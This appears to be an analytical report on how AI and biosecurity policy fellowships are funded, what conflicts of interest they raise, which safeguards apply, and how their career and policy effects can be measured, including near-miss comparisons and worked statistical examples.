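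One fellow in the first group had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau, and another had studied algorithmic fairness and joined a project on equity in public technology. Raji's complaint therefore applies better to the overall balance of funding than to every fellow. How serious it is depends on whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another. A spokesman for RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funds, said that analysts could discuss both. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, doubted that Congress could, and feared that it would act on AI once and then stop paying attention.

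Levine and Raji also disagreed about who would gain from licensing. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones building less dangerous systems. That is true for small companies that stay small, but one that wants to build the most powerful models would face a cost that OpenAI could bear more easily.

Politico showed that one donor's money had put people near important decisions. It did not identify a clause that a fellow had written to suit the donor, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. The public therefore could not tell whether the fellows' access had changed anything.

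The reply that others do the same was true but not very reassuring. Two months later, Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had supplied about 35 per cent of the money for six new AAAS fellows working on AI in the Senate. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had suggested the programme and helped raise the money. Horizon contributed $150,000. All five companies could gain or lose directly from the laws those offices were writing, so the conflict was plainer than in Open Philanthropy's case. AAAS said that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked.

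### The argument moves to chip exports

Most critics in 2023 worried about licensing and about neglected harms. Conservatives later took up the criticism and focused more on limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to four agencies in 2024 to ask which AI staff they had borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* notes that agencies do not have to report these assignments to the Office of Personnel Management. Cruz accused large technology companies of using such staff to influence policy from inside government.

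In November 2025 the Washington Examiner published another article on Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's profiles of two fellows described their work on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill that August to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

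Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum, and that the host organisation determines the fellows' work. The placements fit that account, with nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon added that some fellows were sceptical of export controls and of effective altruism. Many national security conservatives want export controls for their own reasons, so Banks would have needed little persuasion from a fellow.

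The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes an earlier case that did not involve Horizon. Jason Matheny, a White House adviser under President Biden, used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

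This is weaker evidence of a paid conflict than it first appears. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. Anthropic's letter came after the policy, so it shows the company agreed with the limits, not that it asked for them. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already share their views. Buchanan said he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

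Open Philanthropy, the name used in older disclosures, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reports that the organisation had been bothered by its press coverage, especially Politico's, and had also hired more political communications staff. In the same year, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, but selling the shares would have separated his interests from Anthropic's more fully, because the charity will have more to give away if the company does well.

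### When the audience is a room full of governments

A senator who takes bad advice from a fellow is accountable for the result. In Geneva, by contrast, a fellow may advise several delegations that neither employ nor supervise them, and the delegations share no ethics committee that could receive complaints. Where a forum works by consensus, a single delegation that distrusts the fellow behind a proposal can also block it without proving anything against them.

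Fellows can be suspected of serving a government, a company or a cause. An American biologist with a defence grant may seem to represent the US government. The Polymath fellow who works for Palo Alto Networks is employed by a company that sells cybersecurity, and two of the programme's four current positions depend on a fund linked to effective altruism. These ties do not make anyone's advice wrong. Kevin Esvelt, for example, argued for compulsory screening of DNA orders and helped to found SecureDNA, which does such screening. He had good scientific reasons for both, but a delegate whose country would have to pay for screening ought to hear about his role in SecureDNA along with his argument.

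Western officials also fear foreign influence. In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI, the London think tank, had registered as a foreign agent, according to FedScoop. GovAI had planned to co-host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) quotes a complaint that Europeans were crossing the Atlantic to promote their efforts to control AI. GovAI advertises that its alumni work in American think tanks, British and European government bodies and leading AI companies. These career prospects will appeal to applicants, but they may also make GovAI look like a foreign lobby to an official who already distrusts it.

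A different funder may only make different people suspicious. A US government grant would satisfy people who distrust billionaires but alarm the Russian delegation. Money from a Swiss charity, such as the foundation that funds the other two Polymath positions, is about as neutral as funding for a Geneva programme can be.

The US House tells members not to give foreign fellows duties that would let the fellows influence American policy to benefit their home countries. A fellowship in Geneva cannot copy that rule, because every fellow is foreign to nearly every delegation. GCSP could instead tell delegations each fellow's nationality, employer and government grants before a briefing, and let them ask for someone else.

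### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Disclosure should come first, because the other safeguards are hard to check without it. Disclosure means the programme names who pays each fellow, how much, and where the fellow works. In practice, people often ignore disclosure rules. POGO compared an AAAS list of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018 with the forms on file, and found that only 30 per cent of the fellows had submitted both required forms. About 14 per cent of the pay reports filed from 2016 to 2018 did not name the source of the money. The forms were kept on paper in a Senate office, where few people would look.

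A complete disclosure form can still name an intermediary instead of the real donor. Some fellows, for example, listed AAAS as their sponsor when a partner organisation was paying them. A programme can avoid this by publishing the original source of its funding before anyone asks. In 2025, NBC News ran a story about OpenAI by a reporter on an outside fellowship that was partly funded by one of the groups mentioned in the story. Tani reports that NBC added a note about the funding only after OpenAI complained. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict, because a delegate who knows who funds a fellow can be careful but still won't know which of the fellow's statements to doubt.

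A programme with several funders can risk offending one of them. Horizon has moved towards this kind of funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists 11 funders that gave a total of $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 per cent. The next two largest funders, National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, gave $14 million between them, but both pass on money from other donors, so the filings do not show who originally gave it. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon accepts no corporate or government money.

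Three funders who disagree about AI protect a fellowship from donor influence better than eleven who share one view. Funders with differing views are especially hard to find for work on catastrophic risk, because few donors support it. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity fellow in Horizon's first group, later co-wrote the warning about mirror life, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for both the fellowship and the warning. An organiser can ask whether the programme would close if its largest funder left tomorrow. If so, that funder has influence over the programme, even if it never uses it.

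Most programmes already keep funders out of selection, and AAAS, Horizon and Open Philanthropy all cite this in their defence. It prevents the crudest abuse, a company picking its own person for a committee. But the funder has usually made the biggest choice, what the posts cover and where they are, before selection begins. Mundie, for example, had already persuaded AAAS to create posts on AI in Congress that autumn before any fellows were chosen. Selectors may also come from the funder's circle. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, according to the Washington Examiner. Selection would be more convincing if the panel included someone from outside that circle, such as a researcher on present harms, and if the programme published its criteria.

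Once the fellowship starts, the host assigns the fellow's work, which protects against a funder who tries to give instructions. POGO reinforced this in its own fellowship by talking with fellows only about matters such as pay and administration. But an office that takes a fellow because nobody there understands AI cannot easily notice when the fellow's technical advice favors one side. A senator's chief of staff can reject a bill as politically foolish, but may not know that its definition of a dangerous model leaves out a rival approach. Offices can reduce the problem by asking a second expert, with different funding, about any claim that a decision depends on.

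Recusal means that fellows stay out of matters in which they or their funder have an interest. POGO asked finalists about their affiliations, and some fellows had to sell assets or step aside from particular work. Stretton says this caused no undue burden. Recusal works well when the matter is narrow, such as a contract for a former employer, but not when the funder's interest is as wide as the fellow's subject, since an AI fellow who stepped aside from AI would have nothing left to do. A workable rule is to recuse fellows when a funder, or a past or present employer, could directly gain or lose money, and to rely on disclosure when the funder only has an opinion. A Polymath fellow from a cybersecurity company could then brief diplomats on attacks against AI systems, but would leave the room when they discussed which products to buy.

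The last safeguard is to limit secondments, in which a company lends an employee and usually keeps paying them. The IPA already excludes companies as lenders, but a company can fund a nonprofit that is eligible, and the House manual's pharmaceutical example permits lending an employee directly to Congress. TechCongress goes further by refusing all corporate money, although its first backer was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

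A complete ban on employees of the companies that build the strongest AI systems would exclude many of the people who understand those systems. Mundie argued that good policy requires talking to those who do the work. Governments can still talk to these employees in hearings and briefings, where everyone knows whom they represent. If a programme takes a company's employee, the fellowship should pay the salary, and the fellow should give up any shares whose value the work could affect.

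A fellow's next job can also create a conflict of interest. Someone who expects to return to an AI company in a year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whoever funds the fellowship. Stretton proposes a one-year ban on former House fellows lobbying the office they served. This would stop them from immediately profiting from their contacts as lobbyists, but they could still return to the company and tell its lobbyists whom to call.

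## Measuring whether a fellowship works

Some fellowships bring more people into government. In four American programmes, fellows were far more likely to hold a government job the following year than finalists who nearly joined. But those programmes recruit for public service in general, not for technical work on catastrophic risks. Horizon and TechCongress publish retention rates, the share of former fellows who work in policy afterwards. This is weaker evidence, because the two programmes define policy work differently and the rates don't measure how many of those people would have gone into policy anyway.

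### What the published rates count

In its call for 2027 fellows, as reposted by Binghamton University, Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved to full-time roles in policy and government. It gave the same figure in a July 2025 advertisement, and added that 100 per cent had gone on to policy jobs, public service or graduate programmes. The difference is presumably people who went back to study, some of whom may never return to policy.

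In a 2026 job advertisement, Horizon wrote instead that "a large majority" of alumni stay in policy and public service. That is a different claim, because a fellow who took a job at the Commerce Department and left for an AI company eight months later moved into policy but didn't stay. Horizon has placed fellows only since 2022, so even its earliest alumni have had just a few years to leave.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, assessed Horizon when it had placed a little over 50 fellows. It interviewed several current and former fellows and several people who work in policy. Every fellow it interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommended Horizon to donors but thought it was too early to judge the effect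 on careers with confidence. It mentions no interviews with rejected applicants, who could have described what similar people do without a fellowship.

Travis Moore of TechCongress told Roll Call that two-thirds of the programme's graduates move into public service and nonprofit organisations. By TechCongress's earlier count, only about a quarter of its fellows had become full-time congressional staff. Both figures can be right because the first covers a broader category, in which a nonprofit might be a think tank, a campaign group or a hospital. Some fellows also worked in that category before the fellowship. Lars Erik Schonander, for example, joined TechCongress from a policy nonprofit, the Foundation for American Innovation, and would have counted towards the two-thirds if he had gone back there.

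The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that advises the state, launched a state version of the AAAS fellowships in 2009 and has trained 172 scientists with doctorates through it. Alberts, who helped to start the programme, and four co-authors (2025) report that roughly 84 per cent of alumni work in policy-related careers. Only 36 per cent work for the state government, and the other 48 per cent have what they call adjacent roles in Sacramento, the state capital.

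In an older CCST brochure (2017), the share of fellows hired by the legislature or state agencies is 50 per cent. That includes everyone the state had hired since their fellowship, even if they had left again, while the later figure of 36 per cent covers only people who still work there. The difference therefore doesn't show that the state's share has fallen.

The strictest measure, whether fellows still work in government two jobs after the fellowship, gives by far the lowest rate. Sarah Schacht traced 438 former fellows of three programmes that bring technologists into government: Code for America, Fuse Corps and the Presidential Innovation Fellows. According to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, only 76 of them, or 17 per cent, met this standard. The rates for the three programmes were all between 16 and 20 per cent.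 About a fifth of the fellows became suppliers to the government within two years. Schacht found that a surprising number had no public trace online, so some may have stayed in government without her knowing.

| Programme | Published rate | What counts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 2026 | Over 90% | Moving to a full-time role in policy or government | After the fellowship, no date given |
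| Horizon, 2025 | 100% | The same, or a graduate programme | After the fellowship, no date given |
| TechCongress, 2026 | About 67% | Moving to public service or a nonprofit | No date given |
| California, 2024 | 84% | A policy-related career | At the time of the count |
| California, 2017 | 50% | A job with the state legislature or a state agency | At any time since the fellowship |
| Three technology programmes | 17% | Government work | Two jobs after the fellowship |

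Readers cannot rank the programmes from this table. An invented group of 30 former fellows shows how much the retention rate depends on who counts as retained. Suppose 12 work in government, six in think tanks, three in other nonprofits, two in the policy teams of AI companies and two elsewhere in industry. Three more are studying, and the programme has lost touch with the last two. If only government counts, the retention rate is 40 per cent. Adding think tanks raises it to 60 per cent, and adding other nonprofits raises it to 70. Including the students and the company policy teams brings it to 87 per cent. If the programme also excludes the two people it has lost touch with from the total, it can truthfully report 93 per cent.

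A programme could avoid the problem by publishing the full breakdown for everyone who started the fellowship, at a fixed time, such as two years after it ended. Readers could then apply their own definition.

### Who would have gone into policy anyway?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a programme spends $150,000 on each of 27 fellows, about $4 million in all, and 90 per cent of them stay in policy. Dividing the total cost by the 24 who stayed gives about $167,000 per policy career. That is too low, because some of the 24 would have found policy jobs without any help. Accounting for what would have happened without the programme, which evaluators call the counterfactual, can change the result a great deal.

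| Would have entered policy anyway | Stay after the fellowship | Careers added | Cost of each added career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (about 16 people) | About 24 | About 8 | $500,000 |
| 30% (about 8 people) | About 24 | About 16 | $250,000 |

The programme advertises the same 90 per cent in both cases. To get the true cost, a donor has to divide the $150,000 cost per fellow by the difference the fellowship makes, which is 0.3 in the upper row and 0.6 in the lower one.

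The easiest way to raise a retention rate is to choose people who are already moving into policy, but a fellowship changes these people least. An applicant who has spent evenings at committee hearings is more likely to stay in policy than a chemist who has never met an official. But if the chemist stays, the fellowship is more likely to be the reason. GCSP has the same difficulty with scientists who were already advising governments before it appointed them.

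Even when a fellowship brings someone into policy who would not otherwise have entered, the benefit may be smaller than it seems. If a former fellow gets a State Department job that would otherwise have gone to someone who knew as much about AI, the department is no better off. It gains more if it would otherwise have hired someone with no technical training, or nobody. Other fellows may have entered policy anyway, only later. If a fellowship brings someone in three years earlier, it adds three years of work, so a donor comparing programmes would do better to count the years of policy work each one adds than the number of people who enter policy.

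### Comparing fellows with people who nearly got in

When a programme has enough fellows, the best way to estimate what they would have done without it is usually to look at applicants who narrowly missed selection, since they wanted the same thing and were almost as strong.

Linos, Sciepura and Wall made this comparison in *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (2025) for 2,141 fellows and finalists of Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows programme. The finalists had reached the last stage but received no offer or found no placement. The researchers took both groups' job histories from public professional profiles, covering up to ten years before the application and up to nine years after it, and compared how much each group's employment changed. If fellows had already been, say, five percentage points more likely to work in government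 before they applied, that difference would not count as an effect of the fellowship.

In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a job in federal, state or local government. The gap shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists were more likely to go into universities, consulting, law or other private work, but 57 per cent of them still worked in government at some point in later years. That figure can't be used directly in the calculation above because it includes people who worked there only briefly.

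The study has some weaknesses as a guide to technical fellowships. Some of its finalists passed the selection but found no placement. If agencies had good reasons to turn them down, or if they had lost interest, part of the 30 points reflects differences between the people rather than the effect of the fellowship. The study also doesn't count think tanks as government, so it would count many successful Horizon fellows as having left.

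It also can't show why fellowships work. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the main problem seems to be access to government, not motivation, because ordinary applications are slow and confusing. Some agencies can hire fellows directly when their term ends. If direct hiring explains much of the effect, a programme whose fellows must then go through normal federal hiring could have a smaller effect, and governments could get part of the benefit more cheaply by simplifying hiring.

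If Horizon did have a 30-point effect, each added government career would cost about $510,000 before staff costs, based on $153,000 in pay and benefits for a mid-level fellow. Horizon could check whether that is roughly right, because it interviews finalists every year and knows whom it turned down.

### When the rejected don't reply

Surveys are a common way to follow former applicants, and a cancer research fellowship shows how they can go wrong. The US National Cancer Institute's fellowship trains scientists in cancer prevention for up to four years. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues, 2015) compared 119 alumni with 85 applicants who reached the interview stage but received no offer. It found that 52.1 per cent of the alumni spent most of their working time on cancer prevention, against 15.3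 per cent of the applicants. The gap remained large after adjustments for age, discipline and other differences.

The survey reached 59 per cent of alumni and 43 per cent of applicants. It also left out anyone who had quit the fellowship within a year, which probably makes the programme look slightly better than it is, because people who leave early are likely to include those who found the field didn't suit them.

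The institute repeated the exercise in 2024. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues, 2026) found that 49.2 per cent of alumni spent at least half their time on cancer prevention, against 30.6 per cent of applicants. Some 87.9 per cent of alumni and 59.2 per cent of applicants did any such work. The retention rate from the same survey therefore depends on how much cancer prevention work someone must do to count as having stayed in the field.

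The gap for people who mainly do this work had fallen from 37 points to 19 since the earlier survey. The fellowship may have become less effective, but the survey itself could also explain the drop. *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program*, a companion paper on mentoring, gives response rates of 72.4 per cent for alumni and only 16.2 per cent for applicants. Someone who was turned down years ago and now works in another field has little reason to answer questions about cancer prevention. The 52 applicants who replied were probably more likely to have stayed in the field than those who didn't, which would make the fellowship look less useful than it was.

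Evaluators can avoid much of this by looking alumni up online. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows*, a study of a Canadian programme that places researchers in health organisations, traced 87 of 91 alumni through social media without contacting them about their jobs. This would work less well for fellows who go into intelligence or weapons policy, since some may not have a public profile.

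### A test with 30 people in each group

To run a near-miss comparison, an organiser has to prepare before choosing anyone. The selectors score every finalist and keep the scores, and all finalists agree to let someone look up their careers later. The organiser also writes down what will count as a policy job and when the jobs will be counted, so that nobody can choose these after seeing the results. Anyone who accepts a place counts as a fellow in the comparison, even if they quit early. Ideally, the person who classifies the jobs doesn't know who was a fellow.

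Suppose that two years later 27 of 30 fellows work in policy and so do 18 of the 30 finalists who just missed out. The rates are 90 and 60 per cent, a difference of 30 points. With groups this small, luck could account for a good part of it. The standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 30 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 30) ≈ 0.105, or 10.5 percentage points.

The 95 per cent interval is 30 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 to 51 points. The fellowship very probably helped, but a donor still doesn't know whether it was good value, because at $150,000 a fellow, an added career could cost from about $300,000 to $1.6 million.

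After four classes with the same results, each group would have 120 people and the interval would narrow to about 20 to 40 points. AAAS could reach that sample size much faster, because it normally takes about 180 new fellows a year and has many finalists who do not get a placement.

Small effects are much harder to find. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, used official records on applicants for an American research fellowship and found that it raised the chance of later research awards by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. If a policy fellowship raised entry into policy from 60 to 65 per cent, an evaluator would need nearly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, far more than any programme on catastrophic risk has.

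Finalists who narrowly miss one fellowship in this field may win another. If half of Horizon's near misses go to GovAI or IAPS, comparing them with Horizon's fellows partly measures Horizon against those programmes. That is useful to a donor choosing between them, but it understates the effect of doing any fellowship at all. The evaluator should record what else the finalists did and report results with and without those who joined a similar programme.

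A lottery would give better evidence of whether a fellowship works. If selectors can't separate 40 good candidates for the last 20 places, they can draw names, and any later difference between the two groups is then due to the fellowship or to chance. Organisers tend to dislike this because they trust their own judgement, but those with thousands of applicants, as FAS had this year, have reason to question whether the 21st candidate was worse than the 20th.

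None of this works for a group of four. If GCSP compared four Polymath fellows with four near misses, it might find that all four fellows but only one of the others went on to advise a government. Even that result would occur by chance about one time in 14 if the fellowship had no effect and any five of the eight were equally likely to become advisers. An affiliation isn't meant to change careers anyway. GCSP needs evidence about particular cases instead, like the public records on Esvelt, Adamala and Scott-Hayward. That evidence would be more convincing if each fellow and GCSP wrote down at the start what they expected the fellow to do without the appointment.

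### Skills, careers, decisions and risk

Evaluators need to distinguish four levels of result, because a fellow can learn a great deal and then leave policy, or stay for 20 years without changing anything.

| Level | A useful measure | Where the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Work samples from before and after, graded by officials who don't know which is which | Mostly participants' opinions of their own progress |
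| Careers | Fellows compared with near misses after two and five years | A clear effect in general US government fellowships, and only retention rates for Horizon and TechCongress |
| Influence on decisions | A changed decision that the official and a document both confirm | Reports by fellows and their hosts, and individual cases |
| Reduced risk | Safer practice in laboratories, companies or armed forces | None of these evaluations measures it |

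Programmes usually measure skills by asking fellows, as the Existential Risk Alliance did in 2023. A career fellowship for medical professionals also asked its participants, and *Development and evaluation of an extra-curricular programme* reports that 36 of 42 felt it had a moderate or major effect on how they thought about their future careers. Such answers are useful because a programme that fellows dislike probably has something wrong with it, but the answers are a poor guide to anything else. In the 2024 cancer survey, 98 per cent of alumni would have taken part again, yet they were not significantly more likely than the rejected applicants to hold leadership positions.

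Testing fellows is better than asking them what they learned. A programme could give fellows an hour to write a one-page brief on an unfamiliar proposal in the first week, then set a similar task in the last. For diplomats on a short course, UNIDIR could provide a draft clause containing a technical mistake and count how many participants find it before the course, at the end of the week and six months later. It could also count how many still work on the subject when the next negotiation opens, because diplomats change posts so often that even a good course could have little effect on the talks.

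Influence on decisions is harder to measure, but California made a serious attempt. Its first big donor, the Moore Foundation, required regular evaluations by outside consultants, who examined whether fellows' technical advice had led to the approval, improvement or rejection of legislation. According to Alberts, the consultants interviewed fellows and legislative staff, read the programme's files and watched selection interviews. In a survey after the first decade, 89 per cent of 67 former fellows said their office had changed course after they pointed out a mistaken technical interpretation. More than half said this happened every week or month.

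The question about correcting mistakes was a good one, because a correction is a specific event that other people in the office might remember. But the figures rely on fellows' accounts of their own importance. An evaluator could ask each fellow for the clearest example, then ask the legislator's chief of staff about the same bill without mentioning the fellow's claim.

After its first three classes, TechCongress commissioned an evaluation from the consultant David Shorr, who interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. Shorr explains in *Our first three years* that the aim was to learn how fellows could quickly become useful to an office. He found that those who paid attention to the tasks their colleagues were doing could take on more responsibility within a month or two. That is practical advice for someone with a one-year term, but it doesn't show whether the office made better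 decisions or whether a fellow contributed more than an ordinary new employee would have.

The AAAS fellowships at the US foreign aid agency were monitored more closely. The contractor that employed the fellows there wrote a final monitoring report for USAID on 133 who served between 2018 and 2022. Every year a programme manager held a visit of about an hour that included separate conversations with the supervisor and the fellow. Supervisors had to rate whether the fellow's scientific input was evident in the office's work. The contractor concluded from these visits, year-end reports and other contacts that the fellows had given "exceptional support". It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and supervisors with a free expert have little reason to complain. Private conversations are still a good idea for any placement programme, because they let a fellow stuck with routine letters say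 so before the year is over.

Donors fund these fellowships to reduce risk, but a reduction in risk is nearly impossible to observe. Suppose, for illustration, that a fellow's work cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The average wait for one would grow from 100 years to about 111, which is too long for any evaluator to observe the difference. Evidence that a fellow influenced policy does not prove a benefit, because the fellow might have persuaded a ministry to adopt a rule that drives dangerous research to less careful countries.

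The nearest practical substitute is to check whether a policy that a fellow worked on is being carried out. If a fellow helped draft a rule on screening DNA orders, the evaluator can check whether suppliers now screen, and can place test orders to see whether they catch a dangerous sequence. Someone then has to argue that better screening makes a catastrophe less likely. That argument may be strong, but the evidence for it has to come from biology and security research, not from data on fellows' careers.

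### Signs that a programme measures only what flatters it

- It presents its placement rate as a result. Horizon's rate of nearly 100 per cent shows that it picks people whom offices want, and that offices will take an expert whose salary someone else pays. It shows nothing about what happens afterwards.
- Its definition of success grows until nearly everyone fits, or changes from one advertisement to the next without an explanation.
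- People who quit early or stopped answering emails disappear from the total.
- It counts activity. CCST's 2017 brochure credits fellows with an effect on more than 800 "bills, hearings, and actions", about 12 for each of the 69 fellows it had trained, and a reader can't tell a rewritten law from a well-organised hearing.
- It asks only the fellows, and asks them in the final week, when they are grateful and have not yet looked for a job.
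- It claims work that a fellow had begun before the appointment, or that several other organisations also paid for.
- It commissions an evaluation and releases only the pleasant parts. TechCongress did better here and published the whole of Shorr's report.
- It never describes a fellowship that failed. A programme that has placed 100 people must have had some bad matches, and an applicant or donor can reasonably ask to hear about one.
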